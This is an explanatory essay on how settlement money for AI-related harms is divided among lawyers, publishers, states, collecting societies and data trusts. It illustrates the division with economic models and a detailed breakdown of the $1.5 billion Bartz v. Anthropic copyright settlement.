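# Who Gets the Money When Companies Pay for AI Harms: Lawyers, Publishers, States, Collecting Societies and Data Trusts

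## Who stands between a company that pays and the people harmed

When a company pays for harm that its artificial intelligence (AI) systems have done, others usually handle the money before any of it reaches the people harmed. Lawyers take a fee for bringing the case. A publisher may own part of an author's claim, and a state that sues in its own name may keep what it wins. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and that money goes to publishers as well as authors, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

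An intermediary is a person or body that claims, holds, divides or keeps money paid for a harm done to others. Without the work some intermediaries do, there would be no money to divide. Judging whether an intermediary has kept too much takes some legal vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Harm in the building and harm in the use

Developers train AI models on enormous quantities of material, which can harm people who never use the product. Examples include an author whose novel a developer copied from a pirate website and a person whose face a company took from a social-media photograph for a recognition database. In such cases the company does much the same thing to a large number of people, the loss to each is usually modest, and many never find out.

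Harm in use comes later, when the finished system acts on someone. Software may wrongly turn down an application for benefits, or a chatbot's reply may endanger a user. The injuries vary widely, and each claimant has to show that the system caused theirs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes claimants who blame OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for self-harm and suicides. One of them is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

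Who brings a claim depends partly on the kind of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews thirteen complaints filed on two days in October 2026. Only one was a proposed class action, in which a few named people sue for a large group and the result binds every member who does not opt out. It concerned OpenAI's acquisition of children's data, the same act repeated across many people. Four were individual suits over injuries to particular users. State attorneys general filed the other eight, which combined both kinds of harm. They accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, citing examples from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

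American law helps explain the pattern. In most class actions for money, claimants must show that their common questions outweigh their individual ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits*, a 2018 primer for the US Congress, illustrates the rule with *Amchem Products v. Windsor*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of people exposed to asbestos. They had encountered different products for different lengths of time, and some were not ill. Chatbot users' conversations probably vary at least as much.

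### Who the intermediaries are and what they do

The usual argument for class actions is that they make small claims worth bringing. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a company cheats a million customers out of $30 each. Hardly anyone will go to court over that amount. "Only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30," as the former federal judge Richard Posner put it. Together, though, the claims total $30 million, which is enough to interest a law firm.

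Class counsel are the lawyers a court appoints to represent the whole group. They normally work for a contingency fee, which is a percentage of the money the case brings in, so they earn nothing if it brings in none. Until then they pay for expert witnesses and document review, and work for years without pay. Their fees from winning cases have to cover their losses on the others. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, an explainer for readers outside the United States, likens this to gambling and notes that fees in class actions can reach a third of the fund or more.

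Class counsel lack a client who will argue with them. They typically pick the named plaintiffs themselves, and a class member who stands to receive $30 has little reason to question a fee that runs to millions. That leaves the judge to scrutinize the deal. In *Managing Class Action Litigation*, a pocket guide for US federal judges, Rothstein and Willging (2010) warn that the two sides stop opposing each other once they settle, and that neither has much incentive to tell the court what is wrong with the deal.

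Class members can protect themselves by opting out, which means giving up any payment but keeping the right to sue alone. Anyone who does nothing stays in the class and loses that right. Rothstein and Willging cite two studies in which about one class member in a thousand opted out. They are wary of reading this as approval, since notices often never arrive or confuse the people who get them. Members opt out considerably more often in mass injury and employment cases, which makes sense because someone with a large claim can find their own lawyer. The right to sue alone has almost no practical value for someone with a $30 claim.

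A settlement administrator, a private company paid out of the fund, traces the class members, sends the notices, checks the claim forms and distributes the money. Separate businesses sometimes offer to fill in the forms for a share of the payout. Rothstein and Willging say that these services can raise the number of claims but seldom make a claim worth more, and that some have run off with the money.

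The size of the fund depends partly on statutory damages, which the law sets per violation and the defendant owes without proof of actual loss. For copyright, the U.S. Code (2025) sets a range of $750 to $30,000 per work and lets the court award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A company that unlawfully copied 10,000 eligible books could therefore owe between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. Samuelson and Wheatland trace statutory damages to cases in which copyright owners had trouble proving their losses, and call the United States an outlier for how freely it lets plaintiffs choose them.

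Books add another kind of intermediary, the co-owner. An author commonly transfers the right to make copies to a publisher, or licenses it exclusively, so both can have a claim when a book is copied. The payment can be divided by a default split, which applies unless the co-owners show that a different one should. This saves the administrator from reading every publishing contract, but the split will be wrong for some of them.

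A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can sue without forming a class. The state sues in its own name, usually under consumer protection law, and residents neither join nor opt out. Whether residents receive any money depends on the settlement and on state law, because the state may pass the money on as restitution or keep it as a penalty. Preparing one case for several states spreads the cost, and the eight suits against OpenAI share the same counsel and large identical passages. Where a state hires private lawyers for a percentage, both the state and those lawyers stand between residents and the money. Attorneys general also monitor class settlements in other parties' suits. Under federal law, a defendant must notify state officials within ten days after a proposed class settlement is filed, so that they can object.

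Collecting societies, also called collective management organisations, mostly arrange payment in advance, so that lawful permission replaces a later claim for damages. Their basic product is the collective licence, a single licence covering the works of many owners, and they collect the fees and distribute them to those owners. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, explain the societies by transaction costs, since negotiating with each user separately can cost an owner far more than the licence is worth. Their paper appears on a collecting society's website, which is a reason to discount its favourable view somewhat, but the cost argument is the same as Posner's about the $30 lawsuit.

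In return the societies keep part of the money. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025), written by two people who work for the societies' international federation, quotes a standard definition under which the deductions cover administration and also "cultural and social purposes". In publishing, authors and publishers usually govern the society jointly. Membership is often voluntary. Under extended collective licensing, once a substantial number of owners have signed up, the law extends the licence to similar owners who have not, though these can usually opt out. A statutory licence goes further, because the law itself allows the use and fixes a payment. Some countries, for example, put a levy on blank discs and phone storage to compensate for private copying.

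The last type is the data trust, in which trustees manage people's data, or their rights over it, under a duty of loyalty to them. Trustees bargain for the whole group because one person's records are worth almost nothing to a developer, while those of ten thousand patients may be worth a contract. They can also refuse a use of the data or go to court over a breach. The trust's running costs would come out of its earnings or a grant.

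### The money share and coverage

For each of these arrangements, we can ask what fraction of the money a defendant agrees to pay reaches the people harmed. We call this fraction the money share.

Money share = (1 − f)(1 − u)(1 − s)

Here f is the share of the fund that goes to fees and costs. u is the share of the remainder that nobody claims and that goes back to the defendant or to third parties. s is the share of the money claimants collect that goes to co-claimants such as publishers. The terms multiply because each deduction comes out of what remains after the previous one.

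In an invented example, a fund of $100 million has f = 0.25, u = 0.10 and s = 0.50. Lawyers and costs take $25 million, leaving $75 million. A tenth of that goes unclaimed, leaving $67.5 million. Co-claimants take half of the remainder, so the people harmed receive $33.75 million, a money share of just under 34%, even though nobody in the example has done anything outrageous.

Coverage is the fraction of the people harmed who receive anything, which the money share doesn't measure. Suppose the invented fund was for a million people, each entitled to an equal portion, and the administrator found and paid 900,000 of them. Coverage is 90%, and each person paid gets $37.50 after the co-claimants' half. If instead there are no co-claimants, only 40,000 people send in a form, and the administrator divides everything left after fees among them, the money share rises to 75% and each claimant gets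 $1,875, but coverage falls to 4%. The other 960,000 people get nothing, and those who didn't opt out have also lost the right to sue.

What happens to unclaimed money matters a great deal. Dividing it among those who did claim brings u down to zero but does nothing for coverage. A reversion clause sends it back to the defendant, and Rothstein and Willging are suspicious of these clauses because they reward a defendant for making claims difficult. Suppose that the lawyers in the invented case take their $25 million, that 80% of the rest reverts, and that there are no co-claimants. The people harmed receive $15 million. The company has then paid only $40 million, so the lawyers' quarter of the settlement is more than 60% of what the company paid.

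Another option is cy pres, which gives leftover settlement money to a charity or institution instead of to the people harmed. The name comes from trust law and means "as near as possible". Rothstein and Willging accept the practice where paying individuals would cost more than they would receive, as with overcharged taxi fares, provided that the recipient's work is close to the interests of the class. Sometimes class members are paid nothing at all. In *Frank v. Gaos*, a case against Google, 129 million class members received nothing, seven charities and nonprofits were to share $6.5 million, and the lawyers received $2.125 million, according to PREVIEW of United States Supreme Court Cases' *129 Million Class Members $0, Charities $6.5 Million, Attorneys $2 Million*. Dividing the charities' money equally, though, would have given each class member only about five cents. The Supreme Court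 took up the case but did not rule on the practice (Mann 2019, *Justices sidestep decision on propriety of “cy pres” class-action settlements*). Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, wrote that such payments "are not a form of relief to the absent class members".

### When a deduction is capture

A low money share does not mean that anyone has overcharged. Intermediary capture is when an intermediary keeps more of a remedy than its service or its own loss justifies, and whoever alleges it has to show it case by case. The first step is to compare what people received with what they would have received without the intermediary. The customer who lost $30 gets $22.50 if the lawyers take a quarter, but she would get nothing without them.

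People harmed by a company would sometimes have recovered money without a private lawyer. In a case against First Databank that Rothstein and Willging describe, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, had already got the company to agree to surrender $16 million to $19 million when private plaintiffs added $8 million. Lawyers who charged a percentage of the total would have been charging for the agency's work as well as their own. In other cases, a better lawyer could have represented the people harmed. When several firms have filed overlapping class actions, a defendant can settle with the weakest firm, which is known as a reverse auction. The class then gets more than it would have with no lawyer but less than it would have with a rival firm, and the second comparison is the fairer one.

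Co-claimants need a different test, which is whether they were harmed too. A publisher that lost sales or licence fees to the copying is also a victim, and its payment compensates a loss. In that case s should be zero in the invented fund, and $67.5 million reaches the people harmed. If the publisher lost nothing and only has a contractual right to half, the figure is $33.75 million. Often the right figure will be between the two, because the same copying can hurt an author and a publisher in different proportions, and it is then safer to give both. A state is harder to classify because it may have borne costs, for hospital care or policing, or it may only have the power to sue.

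### Compensation and deterrence

The money share measures compensation, which makes up the loss of the people harmed. A remedy also aims at deterrence, making the harm expensive enough that the company, and others watching, will avoid it next time. Who receives the money matters little for deterrence, because a company that pays $100 million loses the same amount whether it goes to authors, lawyers or a university. The Google settlement compensated no one in the class, but that did not reduce whatever deterrent effect the payment had. A reversion clause weakens both compensation and deterrence because it returns money to the company that did the harm.

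The two aims can also diverge in the other direction. Statutory damages may exceed any plausible loss, which helps deterrence up to a point. Past that point, the Congressional Research Service notes, a defendant facing ruinous liability may settle a weak claim to avoid the risk of a trial. Some remedies involve no payment. Rothstein and Willging observe that a court order to stop a practice can do more for a class than a small cheque, although it adds nothing to the money share. They tell judges to ask how much such an order costs the defendant, and whether it does more than repeat a duty the company already had.

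## What economic theory says about agents who collect for others

Someone who collects money for others bears the full cost of any extra work but keeps only part of the money it brings in. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal is the person owed the money, the agent is whoever collects it, and the losses from their differing interests are called agency costs. A principal can usually limit these losses by monitoring the agent or hiring a different one. The problem is clearest in class actions, because a class member with $30 at stake will do neither.

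### How hard a lawyer works for a quarter of the money

Suppose that class counsel can obtain a settlement of S(h) by working h hours, that each hour costs them c, and that the judge will award them a share a of the settlement. They choose h to maximize their own profit:

aS(h) − ch

Class counsel who receive a share a of the settlement stop working when aS′(h) = c, where S′(h) is the amount one more hour adds to the settlement and c is what that hour costs them. Counsel and the class together would do best if counsel worked until S′(h) = c. Because a is less than one and each extra hour usually adds less than the one before, counsel stop too early.

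For example, let S = 20√h, with S in millions of dollars and h in thousands of hours, and let c = 1, so an hour costs $1,000. Plaintiffs and counsel together do best with 100,000 hours of work and a $200 million settlement. With a 25% fee, counsel work 6,250 hours and settle for $50 million. Another thousand hours would cost counsel $1 million and add nearly $4 million to the settlement, but their share of the increase would be less than $1 million, so even honest, hardworking lawyers would stop.

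| Fee share | Hours worked | Settlement | Class receives | Counsel keep after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $20m | $18m | $1m |
| 25% | 6,250 | $50m | $37.5m | $6.25m |
| 50% | 25,000 | $100m | $50m | $25m |
| 100% | 100,000 | $200m | $0 | $100m |

A judge who cut the fee from 25% to 10% would raise the money share from 75% to 90% but cost the class $19.5 million. The money share is therefore a poor guide when the size of the settlement depends on the fee. The class does best at a 50% fee only because the example assumes that the settlement grows with the square root of hours. If a 1% increase in hours raised the settlement by 0.2%, the best fee would be 20%. Judges rarely know how much extra hours raise the settlement.

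A different kind of fee does better in principle. Suppose that counsel receive nothing from the first $93.75 million and everything above it. Because they gain the full value of each extra hour, they work all 100,000 hours and settle for $200 million. After costs they keep $6.25 million, the same as at 25%, while the class receives $93.75 million instead of $37.5 million. But the judge needs a fair idea of what the case is worth, because with a threshold above $100 million, counsel would lose money and turn the case down.

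The legal version of the argument comes largely from articles that John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, published in 1986 and 1987. Coffee thought "independent entrepreneur" described class counsel more accurately than "agent of the client" did. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller took up the theme in 1991, as Gilles and Friedman (2006) recount in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*.

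Courts have also tried paying lawyers by the hour. Under the lodestar method, the judge multiplies counsel's hours by a reasonable rate and adjusts the result for risk and quality. Counsel then profit from every hour, useful or not, and gain nothing from a larger settlement. Coffee warned that this made it easier for the two sides to agree to a low recovery in exchange for a high fee. Macey and Miller added that it burdened judges and encouraged lawyers to exaggerate their hours. But they also noted that percentage fees give lawyers a windfall when damages are large and the case costs little to prove. By 2006, according to Gilles and Friedman, most federal appeals circuits started from a percentage and checked it against the hours. Judges face the same choice in AI settlements, including the Anthropic one.

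The example assumes that lawyers never lose a case, so it understates the share that real lawyers need. It also leaves out reputation, which may push lawyers to work harder than their share of one case would justify.

### Does it matter who receives the money?

Gilles and Friedman accept that class counsel pursue their own interests, but say this does little harm when the claims are small. In their view, all that matters is whether the company bears the full cost of what it did, "not to whom it pays those costs". They argue that most people care little about recovering a trifling sum, and that anyone with a claim worth pursuing can opt out. They add that class actions are bad at paying individuals, so lawmakers who insist on such payments are judging class actions by the wrong standard. Brian Fitzpatrick, another American law professor, has also defended class-action lawyers on grounds of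 deterrence.

This reasoning favours the bottom row of the table, where the lawyers take everything, because the defendant pays most there. It also makes low fees, rather than high ones, the concern, because underpaid lawyers settle cheaply and the company escapes part of the cost. Gary Friedman, one of the two writers, had an interest in the conclusion as a practising class-action lawyer, but had also represented defendants. Coffee has moved some way towards them. In 2006 Coffee described deterrence as the only justification for the costs of securities class actions, and Coffee's later book, *Entrepreneurial Litigation*, aims to save the class action.

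I find the reply persuasive for the customer who lost $30, but only if the company does pay. Cheap settlements let it avoid most of the payment. Suppose the defendant in the example offers to settle after 1,000 hours of work for $20 million, half of it as the fee. Counsel would clear $9 million instead of $6.25 million, and the defendant would save $30 million. The class would receive $10 million instead of $37.5 million, and the company would pay a tenth of the $200 million that a full effort would have won. Counsel and the defendant both prefer this deal, and only the judge can stop it. Gilles and Friedman concede that sell-out settlements and reverse auctions are real threats to deterrence. A reversion clause also reduces what the company pays, because it returns unclaimed money to the company.

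The reply also covers fewer AI cases than it might seem to. Gilles and Friedman leave out nearly all mass injury suits, so their argument does not cover the families suing over chatbot deaths. An author whose claim starts at $750 per book under the copyright statute falls somewhere between the cases they cover and those they leave out. Copyright is also meant to pay for new work, a purpose that deterrence does not capture. Money that stops at an intermediary may still punish the company, but it does not help finance the author's next book.

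### One buyer and many creators

Lawyers collect after the harm, while other intermediaries could bargain beforehand. There is an economic case for these intermediaries even if negotiating took no time or money. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which a single AI developer buys training material from many creators at prices it sets. Each creator decides how much effort to put in, and the cost of effort rises steeply. If the developer can take the work for nothing, creators in the model put in no effort. If it has to pay, the outcome improves, but a buyer with no competitors still pays too little.

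The simplest case is a wholly original creator, whose work overlaps with no one else's. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the developer, and supplying h units costs the creator h²/2. The best level for society is h = 1, where the next unit costs exactly what it is worth. At a price of p per unit, the creator supplies h = p, so the developer pays p × h = h². To get slightly more effort, the developer must raise the price on all of it, so the next unit costs it 2h. It stops where 2h = 1, at h = ½, which is half the best level.

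Creators who follow the common trend lose less because their work largely repeats what others supply, like the twentieth report of the same news event. Even the best arrangement would call for little effort from them, so the developer gains little by reducing it further. In a large market made up entirely of imitators, effort settles at about 79% of the best level. Dai and colleagues call the gap between this 79% and the 50% for original creators the originality penalty. It means that original creators' pay falls further short of what would draw out their best work, not that they receive a lower price per unit.

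In another version of the model, which runs over time, ordinary creators rely on the AI more as it improves. Their work becomes more alike, which lowers the price the developer will pay for everyone's work. Original creators may then leave, and the AI's quality reaches a limit that more imitative material cannot raise.

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators and uses a two-part tariff, meaning a price per unit plus a fixed sum. The unit price is high enough to draw out the best level of effort. On its own, that price would drive the developer away, because with wholly original creators the developer would pay the entire value of what it bought. The fixed sums solve this by moving money between the parties without changing anyone's incentive to work. The intermediary divides the creators' part of the gain according to how much each contributed,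 which removes the originality penalty.

Suppose there are 100 wholly original creators. Under a dominant buyer, they produce work worth 50, receive 25 and bear costs of 12.5, so they gain 12.5 and the developer gains 25. With the intermediary, they produce work worth 100 at a cost of 50. If the intermediary costs 4.5 to run and the two sides split the remaining increase in their combined gain equally, the developer pays 71, of which the intermediary keeps 4.5 and the creators receive 66.5. The developer then gains 29 instead of 25, and the creators gain 16.5 instead of 12.5.

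The intermediary improves on the dominant buyer by only 12.5 in total, so if it cost more than that to run, the two sides would together have less than they started with. If it cost 4.5 and quietly kept another 4, it would wipe out the creators' entire gain, but they would have little reason to leave because they would do no better selling alone.

This cannot happen in the model, because it assumes away every conflict between the intermediary and the creators. The intermediary knows how original each creator is, can verify their effort, and is assumed to keep only its running costs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this. They have a regulated body in mind, note that a private one could bring agency problems, and warn against treating their design as a finished policy. Their result shows that an honest, well-informed intermediary could improve on a market dominated by one buyer, but it gives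 no reason to expect a real intermediary to be either. The lawyer's problem suggests that an intermediary paid by percentage would also settle with the developer too soon.

### When payment costs creators their customers

Paying creators can change what a company chooses to sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like a stock-photo site, where customers can buy a creator's picture or have the platform's AI make one. The AI learns from two creators, one better than the other, and a creator who leaves takes her pictures out of the training data. The platform pays creators directly, without an intermediary.

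If the platform does not pay for training, creators earn money only from sales. The weaker creator stays only while her sales cover her costs. Because the platform wants her data and she could leave, it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough that some customers still buy hers.

A duty to pay for training data removes that protection. The platform must now share part of its AI revenue with the creators whose work it uses, and the weaker creator's share covers her costs even if no one buys her pictures. The platform no longer needs to keep her in business as a seller. It raises the price of creators' pictures, and customers move to the AI, on which it now earns more. They move even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

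Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a platform that pays creators 30% of its revenue. Their formulas give the results below for every 100 customers, in arbitrary units of money.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 4.9 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 34.9 | 7.5 |
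| Customers of the AI | 60.2 | 92.5 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0 | 7.1 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| Customers' gain | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Platform's profit | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Total | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Both creators earn more, although one has lost all her customers and the other most of them. Customers lose almost everything they used to gain, because creators' pictures now cost more and the platform charges the most that people will pay for the AI. The total gain rises because more people get a picture that matches their taste. At these values the platform would rather not pay, so it would pay only if the law required it. As the AI improves, it takes more of the creators' customers until it serves everyone and the creators' only income is payments for data.

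The weaker creator's payment for training is about 7.6, against costs of 0.5. If an intermediary kept nine-tenths of it, she would still stay, because the remaining 0.76 covers her costs and she no longer has customers to fall back on. The threat of leaving restrains an intermediary only when creators can earn money elsewhere, and in this model paying them for data removes that option.

The result depends on the setting. Luo and colleagues find that the weaker creator regains some sales if the AI is hard enough to steer. If payments depend on how much each creator's work improves the AI, a displaced creator whose work contributes little may drop out. The model fits a platform that sells both kinds of picture better than it fits a chatbot developer that copied its training data from the open web. That developer has no creators' sales to protect, and authors can't take back books it has already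 used. Without a threat to leave that payment could weaken, the case for requiring payment looks stronger.

### One licence set by law, or none

In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) compares four legal regimes to see which would serve society best: free use, free use unless the owner opts out, a market in which developers must obtain permission, and a statutory licence at a regulated rate. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, assumes that AI needs a steady supply of new work to stay useful. On that view, creators should be paid to keep new work coming, not to make up for past copying.

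With the values Peukert chose, the statutory licence yields a total benefit of $98.8 billion a year. The licensing market yields $84.6 billion, free use $79.8 billion, and free use with an opt-out $73.9 billion. The statutory licence gives developers access to everything, and its royalty is just high enough to restore the flow of new work. Peukert describes the figures as illustrations of how the model works rather than policy advice.

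Creators might not welcome the statutory licence, even though it comes out ahead. They net about $32.2 billion a year under the licensing market but almost nothing under the statutory one, because the $2.2 billion they receive roughly equals the cost of the extra work. Customers gain nearly $42 billion from the switch. An author who sees the payment as compensation would find it strange, because it pays her to write more and gives her nothing for what the company has already taken.

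Running the licence costs $243 million in the model, or roughly a tenth of what creators receive. Peukert finds that if administration costs too much, the best royalty falls towards zero. The model includes administration costs but not publishers, even though the study lists "rent capture by intermediaries" among the practical obstacles. If publishers took half of the royalties and would have published just as much without them, delivering $2.2 billion to creators would take $4.4 billion, and the study expects consumers to bear most of the cost. The default split between author and publisher therefore affects both how high the royalty must be and who receives it.

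In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), law professor Matthew Sag doubts that any licensing scheme could work for large language models. He points out that one book or post adds approximately nothing to a model trained on trillions of words, so a developer has no reason to negotiate over it. Deals make sense only with owners of large collections, and those owners don't have enough text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce that many.

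Sag thinks a collecting society would not solve this, because no one can reliably trace which works shaped a model's answers. ASCAP, an American society for songwriters, knows which songs people play, and it pays nothing to members who have earned less than the cost of paying them. A society for language models could only divide its money equally among everyone who ever wrote anything online. Sag expects that each share would be too small to send, and that only the large owners who already have deals would receive any money.

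Peukert and Sag disagree less than it seems. Peukert also thinks that obtaining permission work by work is impossible, and wants a statutory licence because it makes permission unnecessary. Sag's point about bargaining is therefore no objection to the licence, but the point about paying people is. If Peukert's $2.2 billion went equally to 100 million people, each would receive $22 a year. Electronic transfers could deliver that, so coverage might be excellent, but $22 is too little to persuade anyone to write a novel. If the same money went to a million professional creators, each would get $2,200, which might persuade some of them to produce more, but the other 99 million people whose words the developers used would get nothing. Whoever designs a statutory licence has to choose between wide coverage and a useful incentive, and the total-benefit figures don't show which to choose.

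Peukert also defends the licence on competition grounds. Private deals favour AI companies that can afford them and publishers large enough to negotiate, while a standard licence would be open to any developer. Peukert discloses membership of two German collecting societies, VG WORT and GEMA. Such societies would probably distribute the fees. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, suggest another way to reduce the cost of bargaining, which is to have AI agents negotiate for individual creators. They also expect new problems, including collusion between agents. Cheaper bargaining would not help much if a single work is worth almost nothing to the buyer, and the creator would have to monitor another agent.

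### Predictions that evidence can test

If lawyers respond to their share of the money, those who expect a higher percentage should work more and win larger settlements than those who expect less in similar cases. Simply comparing fees with settlements won't show this, because settlements also affect fees. Earlier studies cited in *Is the Price Right*, an article on fees in securities class actions, found that fees vary with the size of the settlement, the age of the case and the court. A better test is to compare cases in which different agents pursued the same company for the same conduct.

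The deterrence argument implies that a company's later behaviour should depend on how much it paid, minus any money it got back, and not on who received it. Two companies that paid the same amount, one to its victims and the other to a state treasury, should change their conduct equally. If they don't, who receives the money matters for deterrence as well as for compensation.

Dai and colleagues' model implies that creators who bargain together should be paid more than similar creators who bargain alone, and that the most original creators should gain most. A collecting society that pays by the number of pages or titles would not fit the second prediction, even if it fit the first. Its accounts should also show whether administration takes about a tenth, as Peukert's figures assume, or much more.

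Luo and colleagues' model implies that on platforms that pay for training data, creators' prices should rise, their sales should fall, and weaker creators should stay and earn mainly from data payments. Stock-photo sites are the natural place to test this. Peukert cites studies in which human contributions to such sites fell by about a fifth after the site allowed AI training or AI-made images. None of the studies shows that lost income caused the fall. If it did, contributions should recover on sites that start paying creators.

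Sag's argument has the clearest test. If it is right, money for AI training will go almost entirely to owners of large collections, and individual authors will receive little or nothing unless they have a claim to an identifiable work.

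## Where the money in the Anthropic books settlement went

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson began the class action *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2024. It ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest ever in a copyright class action, which a federal judge approved on 20 July 2026. The owners of nearly half a million identifiable books could claim a share. Court filings account for the fund almost to the dollar, so we can follow the money from Anthropic through the lawyers, the administrator and the publishers to the authors.

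### What Anthropic paid for

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded about five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), two online collections of pirated books. William Alsup, the first judge on the case, ruled in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use and so needed no permission. His ruling did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies, and the two sides settled months before a trial was due on that issue.

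Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), class members can no longer sue over "past AI inputs", which covers both the pirating of their books and any copying of them up to the point where a model produces output. They keep their claims over what the models have produced, such as a chatbot reprinting a chapter, and over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards. They give up claims only for books on an agreed list. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, except any it is legally required to keep.

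Anthropic told the court that no part of either pirated dataset was in the training corpus of its commercially released language models. The judge quoted the statement without making a finding on it. If it is accurate, the $1.5 billion pays for copies that never went into a product Anthropic sells, and an author's cheque is not payment for helping to build Claude. The statement does not cover models Anthropic has kept internal, or books it bought and scanned.

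People still describe the deal as payment for training. In *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved*, the British publisher Bloomsbury told investors the case was about Anthropic "training its AI models on content it had not purchased". Veltman reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that some authors find the money small compared with the continuing threat they see from generative AI. The settlement doesn't address that threat, but it leaves authors free to sue over it.

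### What came out of the fund

The settlement agreement allowed class counsel, the firms Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, to request up to 25% of the fund. They asked for 20%, or $300 million, and later lowered the request to 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, awarded them $101,561,111, or about 6.8%.

The difference comes from the choice between a percentage of the fund and the lodestar, which is the lawyers' hours multiplied by their hourly rates. Federal judges in the western states normally start at 25%, but their appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has warned that a percentage can give lawyers a windfall when the fund is very large. Martínez-Olguín calculated that even 12.5% would pay counsel 6.92 times the value of their time, so she started from the lodestar. Counsel had reported about 22,500 hours up to December 2025 and forecast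 almost 11,900 more through February 2027, at $550 to $2,250 an hour, for a total of $27.08 million. She multiplied that by 3.75 to reflect the quality of the work, the result and the risk of earning nothing.

| | Amount | Share of the $1.5 billion | Per claimed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 | 6.77% | $226 |
| Litigation expenses | $2,635,197 | 0.18% | $6 |
| Reserve for administration and later costs | $18,220,000 | 1.21% | $41 |
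| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | $45,000 | 0.003% | $0.10 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 | 91.84% | $3,063 |

The last column divides the fund by 449,731 claimed works, the final count in Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September. People still quote an earlier figure of about $3,127 a work, which uses the count of 440,490 from when the judge approved the settlement. Class counsel expected interest to have added about $33 million by November, or about $73 a work.

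The lawyers' fee of 6.8% is a low percentage compared with others the judge cited, which include 20% of a $1.976 billion fund for college athletes and about 9.8% of a $415 million fund for technology workers. But the fee is high per hour, at about $2,950 for each hour worked or forecast. The multiplier of 3.75 is also larger than in either of those cases (about 3.3 and 2.5) and close to the top of the usual range of 1 to 4. At 3.75, a firm breaks even if it wins a little more than one such case in four and earns nothing from the others. That seems a reasonable allowance for risk in a suit filed in 2024, when courts had hardly begun to rule on copying by AI companies.

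The award left about $191 more per work than the 12.5% request would have, and about $441 more than the original 20%. The class lost nothing from the fee cut, because counsel had already won the settlement. Under the economic theory, any harm would come in later cases, because the same firms represent clients against other AI companies and now know that a fast, very large win may earn them a smaller percentage. Martínez-Olguín answered that the multiplier already rewards counsel for the hours they saved by settling quickly.

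She is also withholding a tenth of the fee until counsel account for the distribution, and may reduce it if they have worked fewer hours than they forecast. This protects the class from an inflated forecast, but it also gives counsel a reason to use up every forecast hour, as critics of the lodestar would expect. Here, though, the extra hours could go to helping authors in disputes with their publishers. The named plaintiffs asked for $50,000 each and received $15,000.

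JND Legal Administration, the settlement administrator, estimated its costs at about $15 million, or $33 per claimed work. That is small next to a $3,000 payment but more than the full value of a $30 claim. In a data-breach settlement that the judge cited for comparison, administration cost $23 million out of $115 million.

None of the money goes back to Anthropic. If any remains after the administrator has paid every valid claim, the claimants share it in a further round. Only if the sums are too small to be worth sending would the balance go to cy pres, with the court's approval. In the formula for the money share, f is 8.2% and u is close to zero, so an author's share depends almost entirely on s, the part that goes to the publisher.

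### How authors and publishers divide each payment

Each listed work is allotted the same sum regardless of sales, and its owners divide it. For trade and university-press books, the default split is 50/50, which owners could accept or decline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). This default follows a common contract clause under which author and publisher share equally any money they recover from infringers. If either asks for more, their contract determines the split.

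An author who owns all the rights takes the whole payment. This includes self-published authors and authors whose rights have reverted, meaning that the publisher has returned them, often after sales fell below a level set in the contract. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026), a guide from the American writers' organisation, gives the cut-off for reversion as 10 August 2022, the later of the two download dates. A publisher that still held the rights on that day may have a valid claim even if it has since returned them.

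Education titles have no default split between author and publisher. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that the parties decided which books to label as education works and that claimants cannot contest the label. Claimants had to take a percentage from their contract, make a good-faith estimate or say that they did not know. Textbook authors have often signed over the entire copyright in return for a royalty, and few of their contracts mention money from lawsuits. When the contract doesn't mention it, many education publishers have applied the royalty rate. If the author earns a 10% royalty, for example, the publisher claims 90% of the payment.

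| Author's position | Author receives per work | Author's money share |
|---|---|---|
| Owns all the rights | $3,063 | 92% |
| Trade or university press, default split | $1,532 | 46% |
| Education title, publisher takes 90% | $306 | 9% |

If the publisher counts as a victim too, 92% reaches the people harmed in every row.

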